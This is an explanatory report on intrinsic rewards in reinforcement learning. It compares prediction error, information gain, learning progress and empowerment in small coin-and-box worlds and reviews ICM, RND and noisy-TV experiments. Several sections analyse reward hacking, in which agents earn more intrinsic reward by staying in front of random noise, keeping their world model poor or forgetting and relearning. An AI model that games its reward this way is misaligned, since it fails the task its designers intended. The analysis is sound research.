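# Intrinsic motivation formulas: which reward the world and which reward the agent's ignorance

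## What is an intrinsic reward, and how could one reward ignorance?

An intrinsic reward is a score that a learning agent computes from its own experience and predictions, rather than one that someone else gives it for doing a task. Machine learning researchers use intrinsic rewards mostly to get agents to explore, for instance to get a simulated robot to move around a maze before anyone has specified what is worth finding there. The formulas differ a good deal in what they reward, and some reward an agent for not knowing things.

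### Agents, rewards and world models

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program, possibly one that controls a robot or a game character) learns by trial and error. It receives an observation, chooses an action, and then receives a new observation and a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the goal as the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Training shifts the policy toward behavior that raised that sum in the past, and it works the same way whether the reward comes from a game's scoreboard or from a formula inside the agent.

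Usually a person writes the reward for a specific task, and such a reward is called extrinsic. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) explain in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* that this works when feedback follows almost every action but tends to fail when rewards are sparse. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player earns points only for finding an object or reaching the exit of a room. An agent that presses buttons at random hardly ever scores, so it has little to learn from. Programmers can add rewards for intermediate steps, but this takes expert knowledge and often goes wrong. Rewarding a robot for getting closer to its goal in a maze, for instance, requires computing the shortest path, which means solving the navigation problem first.

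Intrinsic rewards fill the gap. In the usual scheme, which Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, also follow, the agent's reward at each step becomes

r = r_ext + β · r_int

where r_ext is the extrinsic reward, r_int is the intrinsic one, and β is a weight that balances the two. The results can be striking. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge with the game's score switched off and only an intrinsic reward, based on prediction error, to go on. It consistently found more than half of the rooms. With both rewards together, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. The best earlier methods had found about half, unless they had expert demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

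Most intrinsic rewards depend on a world model, which is the agent's learned predictor of what it will observe next, given its current observation and action. An agent can plan with such a model, but *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) points out that an inaccurate model leads to planning errors that compound. The prediction error is the difference between the model's prediction and what then happens. When the model gives probabilities, a convenient measure of this error is surprisal, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. An outcome the model considered certain has a surprisal of zero bits, an outcome with probability 1/2 has one bit, and an outcome with probability 1/8 has three.

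### Information, measured with coins

Three quantities from information theory recur in the formulas.

Entropy is the average surprisal of an uncertain event for a forecaster who knows the true odds. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per flip, and a two-headed coin has zero. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because most flips go as expected.

Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces the entropy of another. Suppose someone flips a fair coin out of sight and calls out the result, but gets it wrong one time in four. Before the call, the result has one bit of entropy for a listener. After the call, about 0.81 bits remain, so the mutual information between the call and the coin is about 0.19 bits. If the caller shouts "heads" or "tails" at random, the mutual information is zero.

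The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It can be read as the average extra surprisal a forecaster gets from using the wrong odds. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten but a forecaster believes it is fair, each flip gives the forecaster one bit of surprisal. Someone with the right odds would average 0.47 bits, so the divergence is 0.53 bits. The divergence is not symmetric. If the coin is fair but the forecaster believes it lands heads nine times in ten, the average extra surprisal is 0.74 bits.

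The same divergence can measure how much a belief has changed. Suppose a bag holds one two-headed coin and one two-tailed coin, and someone draws a coin and flips it once. An observer's belief about which coin it is goes from even odds to certainty, and the divergence of the later belief from the earlier one is one bit.

### Uncertainty in the world and uncertainty in the agent

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but they can look the word up in a dictionary, whereas no amount of study will tell them how the coin will land. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, and no data can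 remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman state explicitly that epistemic uncertainty describes the state of the agent, not any random process outside it.

A single coin can involve both kinds of uncertainty. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a coin with an unknown probability of heads. Flipping it many times teaches an observer that probability, but the next flip remains as uncertain as that probability makes it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of uncertainty might not matter for an agent that only has to give an answer. It matters once the agent can act to reduce its uncertainty, which is the purpose of exploration.

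The boundary is less firm than these definitions suggest. Suppose a model can only fit straight lines and the data follow a curve. Some error will remain however much data the model gets. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes two schools of thought about this error. One calls it aleatoric because no straight line can do better, while the other disagrees because a better-suited model could remove it.

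Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, finds a further problem in the phrase "more data". Young's example has one hidden bit and two places to look. The first place shows only fair coin flips unrelated to the bit, and the second shows the bit itself. If all the data come from the first place, the uncertainty about the hidden bit stays at one bit forever, though a single look at the second place would remove it. Whether an uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on which data the agent can collect. I would add that an agent that chooses its own path can, by never going to look, stay uncertain indefinitely about something it could resolve at any time.

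### Four families and a television

Prediction-error methods reward the agent when its world model's forecast is wrong. Information gain rewards the agent for how much an observation changes its beliefs about how the world works. Learning progress rewards the agent for reducing its prediction error through learning. Bhaskara and Wang trace the prediction-error and learning-progress ideas to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. Empowerment rewards influence, measured as the most information that the agent's actions can carry into its later observations. Murphy classes it as a reward for competence rather than curiosity.

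Two of these families give different rewards for the coins. A flip of a coin known to be fair and a flip of the coin from the bag both carry one bit of surprisal, so a prediction-error reward is the same for both. An information-gain reward is positive only for the coin from the bag.

Most arguments about these formulas come back to the noisy TV, which Burda and colleagues call a thought experiment. An agent that is rewarded for its prediction errors comes across a television showing white noise. No model can predict the next frame, so the agent keeps earning reward and stays where it is. Repeated coin flips would have the same effect. Both are examples of a stochastic distractor, a source of endless unpredictable observations that teach the agent nothing.

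The television may already be on when the agent arrives, or the agent may hold the remote control, as Hou and colleagues describe. In the second, action-triggered version, the agent fully controls when the picture changes but has no control over what appears, as *CIG* (2026) specifies for its own test environments. This version defeats some defences that work against the first. For example, a formula that ignores whatever the agent cannot affect will filter out a television that is always on, but not one that the agent switches itself.

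### What a high reward can mean

Three coins show the difficulty with rewarding prediction error. For each coin, the agent's model forecasts heads at 50%, and the agent receives an average reward of one bit per flip.

| Coin | Average surprisal | Part due to the coin's randomness | Part due to the model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Heads nine times in ten | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
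| Two-headed | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The agent sees only the total error. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, make the same point about squared error, which splits into noise (randomness in the world), bias (a systematic fault in the model) and variance (error that comes from the particular data the model learned from). They argue that a curious agent should look for large variance, because that is the part that experience can reduce. But a large total may come from noise or bias instead.

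Burda and colleagues list four causes of high prediction error: (1) the model has seen too few similar examples, (2) the thing it predicts is random, (3) the model lacks necessary information or is too limited to fit what it sees, or (4) training fails to find the best model available. Only the first makes prediction error useful for exploration, and only the second is a property of the world. The third and fourth are defects of the agent that also raise its reward.

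The useful cause is also a form of ignorance, and designers often intend to reward it. *DREAMer-VXS* (2025), which describes an exploring vehicle, lists as an advantage that the agent "naturally focuses on regions where its model is inaccurate". This works as long as visiting such a region makes the model accurate there, so that the reward runs out. It fails if the visit teaches the agent nothing, as with the television. It may also fail if the ignorance persists or returns because the agent forgets, its model is too crude, or it avoids the observation that would settle the matter. An agent is in a degraded epistemic state when it knows less, remembers less or models the world less well than its evidence allows. The central question about any intrinsic reward is whether an agent can earn more of it by being in such a state.

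### Two senses of "world-directed"

A reward is world-directed in the strict sense if facts about the world determine its value, whatever the agent believes. A game score is an example. Aubret and colleagues describe extrinsic reward in much the same way, as a static function of the environment that does not depend on the agent's previous experience.

This standard rules out too much. Suppose an agent earns points for its marks in a fixed exam on the layout of a maze. The reward fails the strict test because the marks depend on what the agent believes, yet forgetting or careless modelling will not improve them. From here on, this report therefore uses the weaker sense, in which an objective is world-directed if the agent cannot raise its total reward by making or keeping its own knowledge worse. Any reward that passes the strict test also passes the weaker one, because under such a reward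 ignorance can change only the agent's actions, and a better-informed agent could have taken the same actions.

The word "total" matters because an agent can collect the same reward repeatedly by undoing and redoing a step. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and might learn to touch it and leave it over and over instead of trying to win. Similarly, an agent that is rewarded for each thing it learns, with no penalty for forgetting, can gain reward by forgetting and relearning. If the penalty for forgetting equals the reward for relearning, the total is zero, even though the relearning step alone has a positive reward.

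For someone choosing what to train an agent on, the most immediate problem is a distorted policy. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that bonuses which mix the two kinds of uncertainty may not fade as the agent learns its environment, and that a lasting bonus can pull the trained policy away from the best one for the task. If β is small and the extrinsic reward is good, the agent may only waste some time, but without an extrinsic reward nothing else draws it away from the television. Murphy calls the broader problem reward hacking, where the agent maximises the reward as written but the result is not what the designer wanted. A reward computed from the agent's own model can be hacked in a particular way, since the agent may earn more by keeping the model poor than by learning, and training favours whichever behaviour earns more reward.

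## What does each formula pay for in the same small world?

The exact formula behind an agent's reward determines whether the agent gains by keeping its model poor. A world of four boxes is small enough to work out each reward by hand. Each box has a window and two buttons, left and right. At each step the agent stands at one box, presses a button and looks through the window.

1. The first box holds a lamp that is always on.
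2. The second holds a fair coin, which a machine flips before every look.
3. The third holds a sealed coin that shows the same side at every look. Before the first look, the agent gives heads and tails equal odds.
4. The fourth holds a lamp with a two-way switch. The left button turns it on and the right button turns it off.

The buttons on the first three boxes do nothing. The agent knows all of this, so it has only the side of the sealed coin left to learn. The fair coin is a one-bit version of the noisy TV.

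### The four formulas

Let a be the agent's action, s′ the observation that follows, and θ the fixed facts about the world that the agent is unsure of. At the third box, θ is the side the coin shows. The agent has a belief p(θ) before it looks and a revised belief p(θ | s′) afterwards. Its forecast p(s′ | a) averages over the possible values of θ, weighting each by how likely the agent thinks it is.

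The prediction-error reward is the surprisal of what the agent sees:

r = −log₂ p(s′ | a)

The agent earns one bit for each flip of the fair coin and one bit for its first look at the sealed coin, because it gave each side a probability of 1/2. After that look, it predicts the sealed coin correctly and with certainty, so looking again earns nothing. The lamp and the switch also earn nothing, because the agent can always predict them.

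Information gain is the KL divergence of the revised belief from the earlier one:

r = Σ p(θ | s′) · log₂ [ p(θ | s′) / p(θ) ], summed over θ

The first look at the sealed coin raises the agent's belief in the correct side from 1/2 to 1, a change of one bit. The other boxes don't change its beliefs. Itti and Baldi call the size of a change in belief Bayesian surprise and measure it in "wows", according to *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013). One wow is a doubling of belief in a model, so the first look at the coin produces one wow.

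*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) uses a second version of information gain, the fall in the entropy of the agent's belief. Before the agent looks, its expected reward is the same under both versions, but the rewards for a single observation can differ. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the sealed coin shows heads, and a blurred glimpse brings it back to even odds. Its reward is 0.74 bits under the KL version, because its belief has changed, but −0.53 bits under the entropy version, because it is now less certain.

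Learning progress is the drop in expected prediction error when the model updates:

r = expected error before the update − expected error after it

For the sealed coin, the expected surprisal of the next look falls from one bit to zero, so the agent earns a reward of one bit, once. For the fair coin, it stays at one bit however often the agent looks, so the agent earns no reward.

Empowerment is the mutual information between action and observation, for whichever way of choosing actions makes it largest:

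E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

If the agent presses a button at random at the switch, an onlooker who sees only the window can always tell which one it pressed. When both buttons are equally likely, the window gives one bit of information about the action, which is the most that any odds allow. At the other boxes, the window gives no information about the action. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that in a world without randomness the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can bring about. They also stress that the random pressing is hypothetical, so an agent can have one bit of empowerment without ever touching the switch.

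The table gives the rewards in bits per look.

| Box | Prediction error | Information gain | Learning progress | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, always on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1 for ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sealed coin | 1 once | 1 once | 1 once | 0 |
| Two-way switch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 for ever |

In the empowerment column, only button presses count as actions. If walking between boxes also counted, the agent would have some influence everywhere, because it could choose what to see next.

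An agent that maximises prediction error ends up at the fair coin and stays there. With information gain or learning progress, it looks at the sealed coin once and then has no reason to prefer any box. With empowerment, it goes to the switch and may never find out what the sealed coin shows. Salge and colleagues accept this, and describe empowerment as a complement to curiosity that picks out good states once the agent knows how its surroundings work.

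### Surprisal is noise plus information

The exact relation between surprisal and information gain follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

p(θ | s′) / p(θ) = p(s′ | θ, a) / p(s′ | a)

The left side is the factor by which the observation raises the agent's belief in θ. The right side is the probability of the observation if θ is true, divided by its probability in the agent's overall forecast. Now take logarithms and average over every θ and s′, weighting each pair by how likely the agent thinks it is. The left side becomes the expected information gain. The right side becomes the entropy of the agent's forecast, minus the average entropy that would remain if it knew θ. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* sets out the same steps. Rearranged, the result is

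H(S′ | a) = average over θ of H(S′ | θ, a) + expected information gain

In words, expected surprisal equals expected noise plus expected information gain.

The outcome of flipping a coin of unknown bias is partly random and partly informative about the bias. Suppose the agent considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. It then gives the first flip a 50% chance of heads, so the expected surprisal is one bit. If it knew the bias, the remaining entropy would be close to one bit for a nearly fair coin and close to zero for a very lopsided one. The average over all biases is 0.721 bits, which leaves 0.279 bits of information gain.

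| What the agent faces | Expected surprisal | Expected noise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sealed coin, first look | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin of unknown bias, first flip | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| The same coin after ten heads and ten tails | 1 | 0.968 | 0.032 |

After ten heads and ten tails, the agent is reasonably sure the coin is close to fair. The next flip is as unpredictable as the first, but the agent expects to learn only about a ninth as much from it.

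This split resembles the earlier one for the three coins, which divided surprisal into the coin's randomness and the model's error. The earlier split used the coin's true odds, which the agent doesn't know, while this one uses only the agent's beliefs, so it can be wrong when those beliefs rule out the truth. For example, if an agent is certain that a two-headed coin is fair, every flip brings one bit of surprisal. That bit comes entirely from the agent's error, but the agent attributes it to noise, and its information gain is zero.

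The zeros in the information-gain column hold only because θ covers lasting facts. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) considers an agent that instead measures information gain about the current hidden state of the world. Every throw of a fair die then earns the agent ln 6 nats, or about 2.6 bits, because it learns how the die landed. By that measure, the fair coin in the second box would earn one bit per look forever, as it does under prediction error.

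Learning progress is similar but not identical to information gain, and its value depends on which forecasts the agent checks. If the first flip of the coin of unknown bias lands heads, the agent's probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

- If the agent asks how much better it would now have predicted the flip it has just seen, the answer is 0.415 bits.
- If it asks how much its expected surprisal for the next flip has fallen, the answer is 0.082 bits.
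- If it adds up the expected improvement over all later flips, the total approaches 0.279 bits, which is the information gain.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that this ordering holds for all experiments in which each result depends only on the action and on θ. On average, the information gain is at least the improvement on later observations and at most the improvement on the observation just made. Aubret and colleagues suggest that the link to information gain may explain why learning progress copes well with randomness.

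Learning progress and information gain can still have opposite signs for a single observation. If the second flip lands tails, the agent's forecast returns to 50% and its expected surprisal for the next flip rises by 0.082 bits, so learning progress measured on that flip is negative. Information gain is positive, at 0.38 bits, because the agent has just discovered that the coin can land both ways.

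### Does noise raise the reward for ever?

Three checks make it possible to compare the formulas on noise and ignorance:

1. Does noise raise the reward for ever?
2. With the world unchanged, does a less informed agent score higher?
3. Can the agent raise its total reward by making its own knowledge worse?

Prediction error fails the first check at the second box. The noise term in the split never shrinks, so the agent receives one bit of reward per flip for as long as it stays.

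Information gain passes, provided that θ covers only lasting facts. EPFL's *Intrinsically motivated exploration*, a set of worked exercises from a university course, shows why with an agent that forecasts by counting past outcomes. The exercise measures information gain as the total change in the agent's forecast probabilities. This equals twice the prediction error divided by roughly n + 1, where the prediction error is one minus the probability the agent gave to the outcome and n is the number of earlier tries. With a fair coin, the prediction error settles at 1/2, so information gain is about 0.05 after 20 flips and 0.001 after 1,000. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves more generally that information gain fades to zero as data accumulate. The proof assumes that the agent's initial beliefs do not rule out the truth, so it does not cover the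 agent with the two-headed coin.

For the coin of unknown bias, the reward per flip shrinks but the total keeps growing. The expected total is about 1.7 bits over the first 20 flips and 4.4 bits over the first 1,000, and each further doubling of the number of flips adds about half a bit. The agent never finishes learning the bias, since its estimate can always become more precise. But the reward per flip becomes so small that the agent will leave the coin for almost anything else worth learning.

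Learning progress in its ideal form also passes, because flips of a coin known to be fair do not improve any forecast. Noise reduces empowerment. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, interprets the empowerment formula as variety minus lack of control, where variety is the entropy of what the agent might observe and lack of control is the entropy that remains once its action is fixed. The fair coin has one bit of each, so its empowerment is zero. A faulty switch that does the opposite of what the agent wants one time in four leaves only 0.19 bits of empowerment.

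A designer can go further and penalize noise. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) starts from information gain and subtracts the expected noise, multiplied by a weight λ. Each flip of the fair coin then lowers the agent's reward by λ bits. After the agent looks once at the sealed coin, it has nothing left to learn, and it prefers any predictable box to the coin flips.

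The arithmetic also holds for trained agents. Elmoznino and colleagues had an agent choose where to measure an unknown function on a plane. The plane was divided like a checkerboard into tiles with high or low measurement noise. An agent trained on surprisal chose the noisy tiles. During training, its reward rose while its measurements became less useful for predicting the function elsewhere. By the end it did worse than an agent that measured at random. Agents trained on either of two forms of learning progress did as well as one trained directly on the quality of the final predictions.

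In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) apply several formulas to the same world. An alarm will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. In inspection mode, a display shows whether the alarm will ever ring and then goes blank. In play mode, the display stays on and answers each button press with a digit that the agent controls and a random color, but it never shows whether the alarm will ring. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes and already knows how the display works, so it learns nothing extra from play mode.

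Viteri and colleagues worked out the best policies mathematically, without any training. Under prediction error, every best policy skips the inspection, however much weight the agent gives to the future, because the random colors keep earning reward. Under information gain with any ordinary discounting (later rewards count for somewhat less), the best policies inspect. Empowerment passes the check on noise but still steers the agent away from evidence. It also favors play mode, because a blank display would take away the agent's influence over the digit.

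### Does a less informed agent score higher?

The second check compares two agents in the same world that differ in one piece of knowledge. In one comparison, only one agent knows which side the sealed coin shows. In the other, only one agent knows how the switch is wired, and the other agent gives equal odds to normal and reversed wiring. The table shows their total rewards over ten looks, with the informed agent first.

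| What only the first agent knows | Prediction error | Information gain | Learning progress | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the sealed coin | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Wiring of the switch | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 10 and 9 |

The agent that does not know the wiring earns more reward than the agent that does under all three knowledge-based formulas, but the same or less under empowerment. Until it has tried a button, it expects the lamp to be on half the time whichever button it presses, so it calculates its empowerment as zero. One press reveals the wiring, and the figure rises to one bit. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that an agent that cannot tell which state the world is in will, on average, calculate an empowerment no higher than that of an agent that can. The rule assumes that the agent's probabilities are sound. An agent with false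 beliefs about its control could calculate too high a figure.

Experiments by Aslanides and colleagues in simulated mazes illustrate the second check. They tested the same kinds of agent with two sets of starting beliefs. In one, the agent knew the layout of the maze and was unsure only where a reward dispenser stood. In the other, it did not know the layout either. Three agents with knowledge-seeking rewards, one based on information gain and two on how improbable the observations were, all explored more of the maze when they started with less knowledge. The information-gain agent had the clearest lead in that condition. In one run, it walked past the dispenser early and went on to explore more than 90% of the maze.

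A reward for curiosity should work this way, because an agent can learn only what it does not yet know. If a formula rewards learning a fact and gives nothing to an agent that already knew it, the ignorant agent gets more reward for that fact. Every reward for learning therefore fails the second check, but failing it does not show that a formula encourages ignorance. A prize for the most improved pupil also favors those who start badly, since they have more room to improve. This does no harm unless a pupil can win by failing the first test on purpose.

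### Why the total decides

The third check is whether the agent can do what that pupil did. Prediction error fails this check with the sealed coin. An agent that looks at the coin ten times earns one bit in total if it learns from the first look, but ten bits if it never updates its forecast from 50%.

Viteri and colleagues use the fact that, for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly, the expected total information gain equals the entropy of its belief at the start minus the entropy at the end, because the steps in between cancel out. At the sealed coin the total is one bit, whether the agent learns the answer from one look or several hints. When there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent rules none of them out in advance, they prove that strictly better exploration always brings a higher expected total. They count one policy as exploring better than another if its record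 of observations could stand in for the other's in every possible world, but not the reverse.

The guarantee weakens when there are infinitely many possible worlds. In the alarm world, if the agent does not discount the future, every policy has the same expected total reward of two bits, so the agent neither gains nor loses by staying ignorant. If it skips the inspection, then as the silence goes on it becomes more confident that the alarm will never ring, and in the long run it collects the same reward as if it had inspected.

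The cancellation depends on the measure of belief change. Viteri and colleagues compare two ways of learning about four hidden fair bits, which make sixteen possible worlds. One action reveals all four bits at once, while the other reveals only three, one at a time. If the reward is KL divergence, the first gives four bits and the second three. If the reward is instead the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities, the first gives 1.875 and the second 3, because each halving of the possibilities adds 1. This second reward therefore favors the action that reveals fewer bits.

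Learning progress cancels in the same way as information gain if the agent always measures its error on the same set of forecasts and a rise in error subtracts from its reward. The total reward is then the starting error minus the final error. For both formulas, this cancellation also requires the agent to remember what it has learned, or to lose as much reward by forgetting as it gains by relearning.

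## Why does prediction error hold an agent in front of random noise?

*A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) proposed rewarding an agent whenever its world model makes a wrong prediction. The agent was supposed to seek out situations that its model predicted badly, and the model would learn from them. As the errors shrank, so would the reward, and the agent would get "bored" and move on to something else.

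Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, pointed out that in a partly random world, the model keeps making errors about the random parts. An agent rewarded for prediction error therefore keeps receiving reward there, although its model cannot be expected to improve. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement instead of error, which is the idea behind learning progress. But improvement is hard to measure in large neural networks, and many researchers went back to prediction error and tried to fix this flaw.

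*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) describes the scheme as a contest over the prediction error, in which training adjusts the world model to reduce the error and the policy to increase it. In predictable parts of the world, the model can reduce the error to zero, so the policy has to lead the agent somewhere new, but in random parts the error stops falling when it reaches the entropy of the outcome.

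Most practical versions use squared error, which amounts to surprisal for a model that forecasts a bell curve of fixed width. If tails counts as 0 and heads as 1, the best forecast for a fair coin is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every flip. In a corridor where the error starts at 4 and halves with each visit, the total reward can never exceed 8. An agent watching the coin reaches that total in 32 flips and receives another 0.25 for every flip after that.

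### Predicting features instead of pixels

An agent that learns from images meets unpredictable detail almost everywhere. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, describe an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can't predict the position of every leaf, so its prediction error stays high even though the leaves don't affect it. They argue that a curious agent should predict the things it controls and the things that affect it, such as a car driven by someone else, and ignore everything else.

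Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) tries to achieve this with three neural networks.

1. An encoder turns each image s into a shorter list of numbers, its features φ(s).
2. An inverse model receives the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training adjusts the encoder so that these guesses improve.
3. A forward model receives the features of the first image and the action, and predicts the features of the second image.

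The reward is the forward model's squared error, scaled by a constant η:

r = (η/2) · ‖predicted φ(s′) − actual φ(s′)‖²

The encoder omits the leaves because the agent's actions don't affect how they move. Encoding them would not help the inverse model predict the action, so training does not push the encoder to include them. The forward model therefore never has to predict them, and they add nothing to its error.

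This argument fails for noise that the agent triggers. Suppose a machine flips a fair coin when the agent presses the left button and does nothing when the agent presses the right one. The agent presses each button half the time. If the coin has turned over between two images, the agent must have pressed left. If it hasn't, the probability of left falls to 1/3. On average, the two images give 0.31 bits of information about the action, but the inverse model can use this information only if the features record which side the coin shows. The forward model then has to predict the result of each flip, which is impossible. With the sides coded as 0 and 1, the average squared error is 0.25 after a left press and zero after a right press, so the agent earns more reward by pressing left.

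The filter can also remove things worth learning. In the world of four boxes, neither button affects the sealed coin, so knowing the coin's side doesn't help predict the agent's action. ICM therefore doesn't need to record it, and the agent may get no reward for learning the one fact it doesn't know. The filter could also remove the car with another driver, which Pathak and colleagues wanted to keep.

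They tested the filter in VizDoom, a 3D game in which the agent had to find a vest in a map of nine rooms. The shortest route took about 270 steps, and only finding the vest earned extrinsic reward. When white noise covered 40% of the image, the ICM agent still got a perfect score. An agent that predicted pixels did much worse, although it had succeeded without the noise. But the noise was always on, so this experiment could not reveal the filter's weakness to noise that the agent triggers.

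### Curiosity in 54 environments

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent that just tries to stay alive will score well.

They compared several kinds of features. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. Curious agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games with features learned by guessing the agent's action, as in ICM, and in 70% with features from a network with fixed random weights. In Super Mario Bros., the agent discovered 11 levels in a larger training run.

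Agents with no access to the score beat random play surprisingly often, even though random play is a low bar. In Breakout, the pattern of bricks becomes more complicated as the ball destroys them, which gives the agent more to predict. Losing the last life brings back the original wall, which the agent has seen many times, so it learns to stay alive. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers lead players through a series of new situations, so that seeking novelty often also scores points. But in a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than random play.

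None of these games showed the problem with noise, so the researchers built an environment that would. They began with a maze of nine rooms, where the agent started in the room farthest from the goal and received an extrinsic reward only for reaching it. The agent never found the goal without curiosity, but with it usually learned to reach the goal every time.

Then they added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features, though given enough time, some runs did reach the goal consistently. These agents also had an extrinsic reward that could draw them away from the television, so the result shows that the television severely distracted them, but not that an agent could never leave it.

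### The same trouble without randomness

Burda and colleagues write that even in a world with no true randomness, "a poor learning algorithm, an impoverished model class or partial observability" can cause the same problem as the television. This matters more than the television does for the question of whether prediction error rewards the agent's ignorance.

The agent that never updates its forecast for the sealed coin is a poor learner. A coin that a machine turns over before every look shows the effect of a weak model class. The coin alternates between heads and tails, so a model that includes this rule and stores the last result makes at most one mistake, on the first look. A model limited to one fixed probability of heads can predict no more than 50% of the looks correctly. Over ten looks, the agent with the better model receives one bit of surprisal as reward, and the agent with the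 cruder model receives ten. A lamp that follows a timetable is an example of partial observability if the agent cannot see a clock.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, suggest the practical case of a warehouse robot watching another robot whose goal it does not understand. The other robot may follow a simple plan, but its movements are as unpredictable to the watching robot as a noisy television.

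The alternating coin contains no randomness, so all nine extra bits come from the defect in the agent's model, and a better model would eliminate them. An agent that kept forgetting what it last saw would gain extra bits in the same way.

### Asking a question with a fixed answer

Random network distillation (RND), the method behind the Montezuma's Revenge results at the start of this report, changes what the model has to predict. It uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each image x into a list of numbers f(x). The predictor network learns to produce the same numbers from the same image. The reward is the squared difference between their outputs:

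r = ‖predictor(x) − f(x)‖²

The numbers are arbitrary, but they are useful because the predictor tends to match them on images like those it has trained on and miss them on unfamiliar ones.

Suppose a television switches at random between eight still pictures. A forward model can never predict which picture comes next. RND instead predicts the target network's output for the picture already on screen, and that output is always the same for a given picture. Once the predictor has learned all eight outputs, the agent gets no intrinsic reward from watching the television, even though it still switches at random.

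Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error. RND is meant to remove two of them, because the target's output is not random and the designer can choose a predictor capable of matching it. The other two are too little data, which is the useful cause, and training that fails to find the best predictor.

The method also relies on the predictor learning imperfectly. A perfect learner might work out the target network from the images it had seen and match it on every other image, so the agent would earn no reward for going anywhere new. Burda and colleagues checked this with handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, then tested it on new examples of that other digit. The error was high when training included few examples of that digit and fell as the number rose. Ordinary training therefore left enough error on unfamiliar images for the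 reward to work.

RND rewards unfamiliar images, so an agent can exhaust the reward without learning what its actions do. Burda and colleagues compared RND with a forward model by changing only the prediction task, so that the predictor had to forecast features of the next image. They used Atari games with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In Montezuma's Revenge, the forward-model agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, a problem the RND agent avoided. At the boundary, one repeated step determined which room filled the screen, so a small random event caused a large prediction error.

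The table gives the average final scores. All three agents also trained on the game score.

| Intrinsic reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,497 | 105 | 0 |
| Forward-prediction error | 400 | 33 | 1,712 |
| RND | 8,152 | 8,666 | 1,859 |

The forward-prediction reward did worse than no intrinsic reward in Montezuma's Revenge, but almost as well as RND in Venture. The damage therefore depends on whether a game has noise that the agent can exploit.

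RND has no such protection against images that are always new. A television showing white noise never repeats a frame, so the predictor would have to learn the target's output for each one. Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested a similar trap in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders by adding an action that replaced the next frame with a random arrangement of small photographs. They trained the agents on intrinsic reward alone. RND and ICM both did better than pixel prediction without this action, but both became trapped when it was available. The researchers suggest that RND fails when a trap contains many new images.

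### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues go back to forecasting the next image, but their aleatoric mapping agent (AMA) also forecasts how wrong it will be. For each pixel, one output of the network gives the expected value and another gives the variance, which is the expected squared error. The reward is what remains after subtracting this forecast:

r = squared error − η · forecast variance

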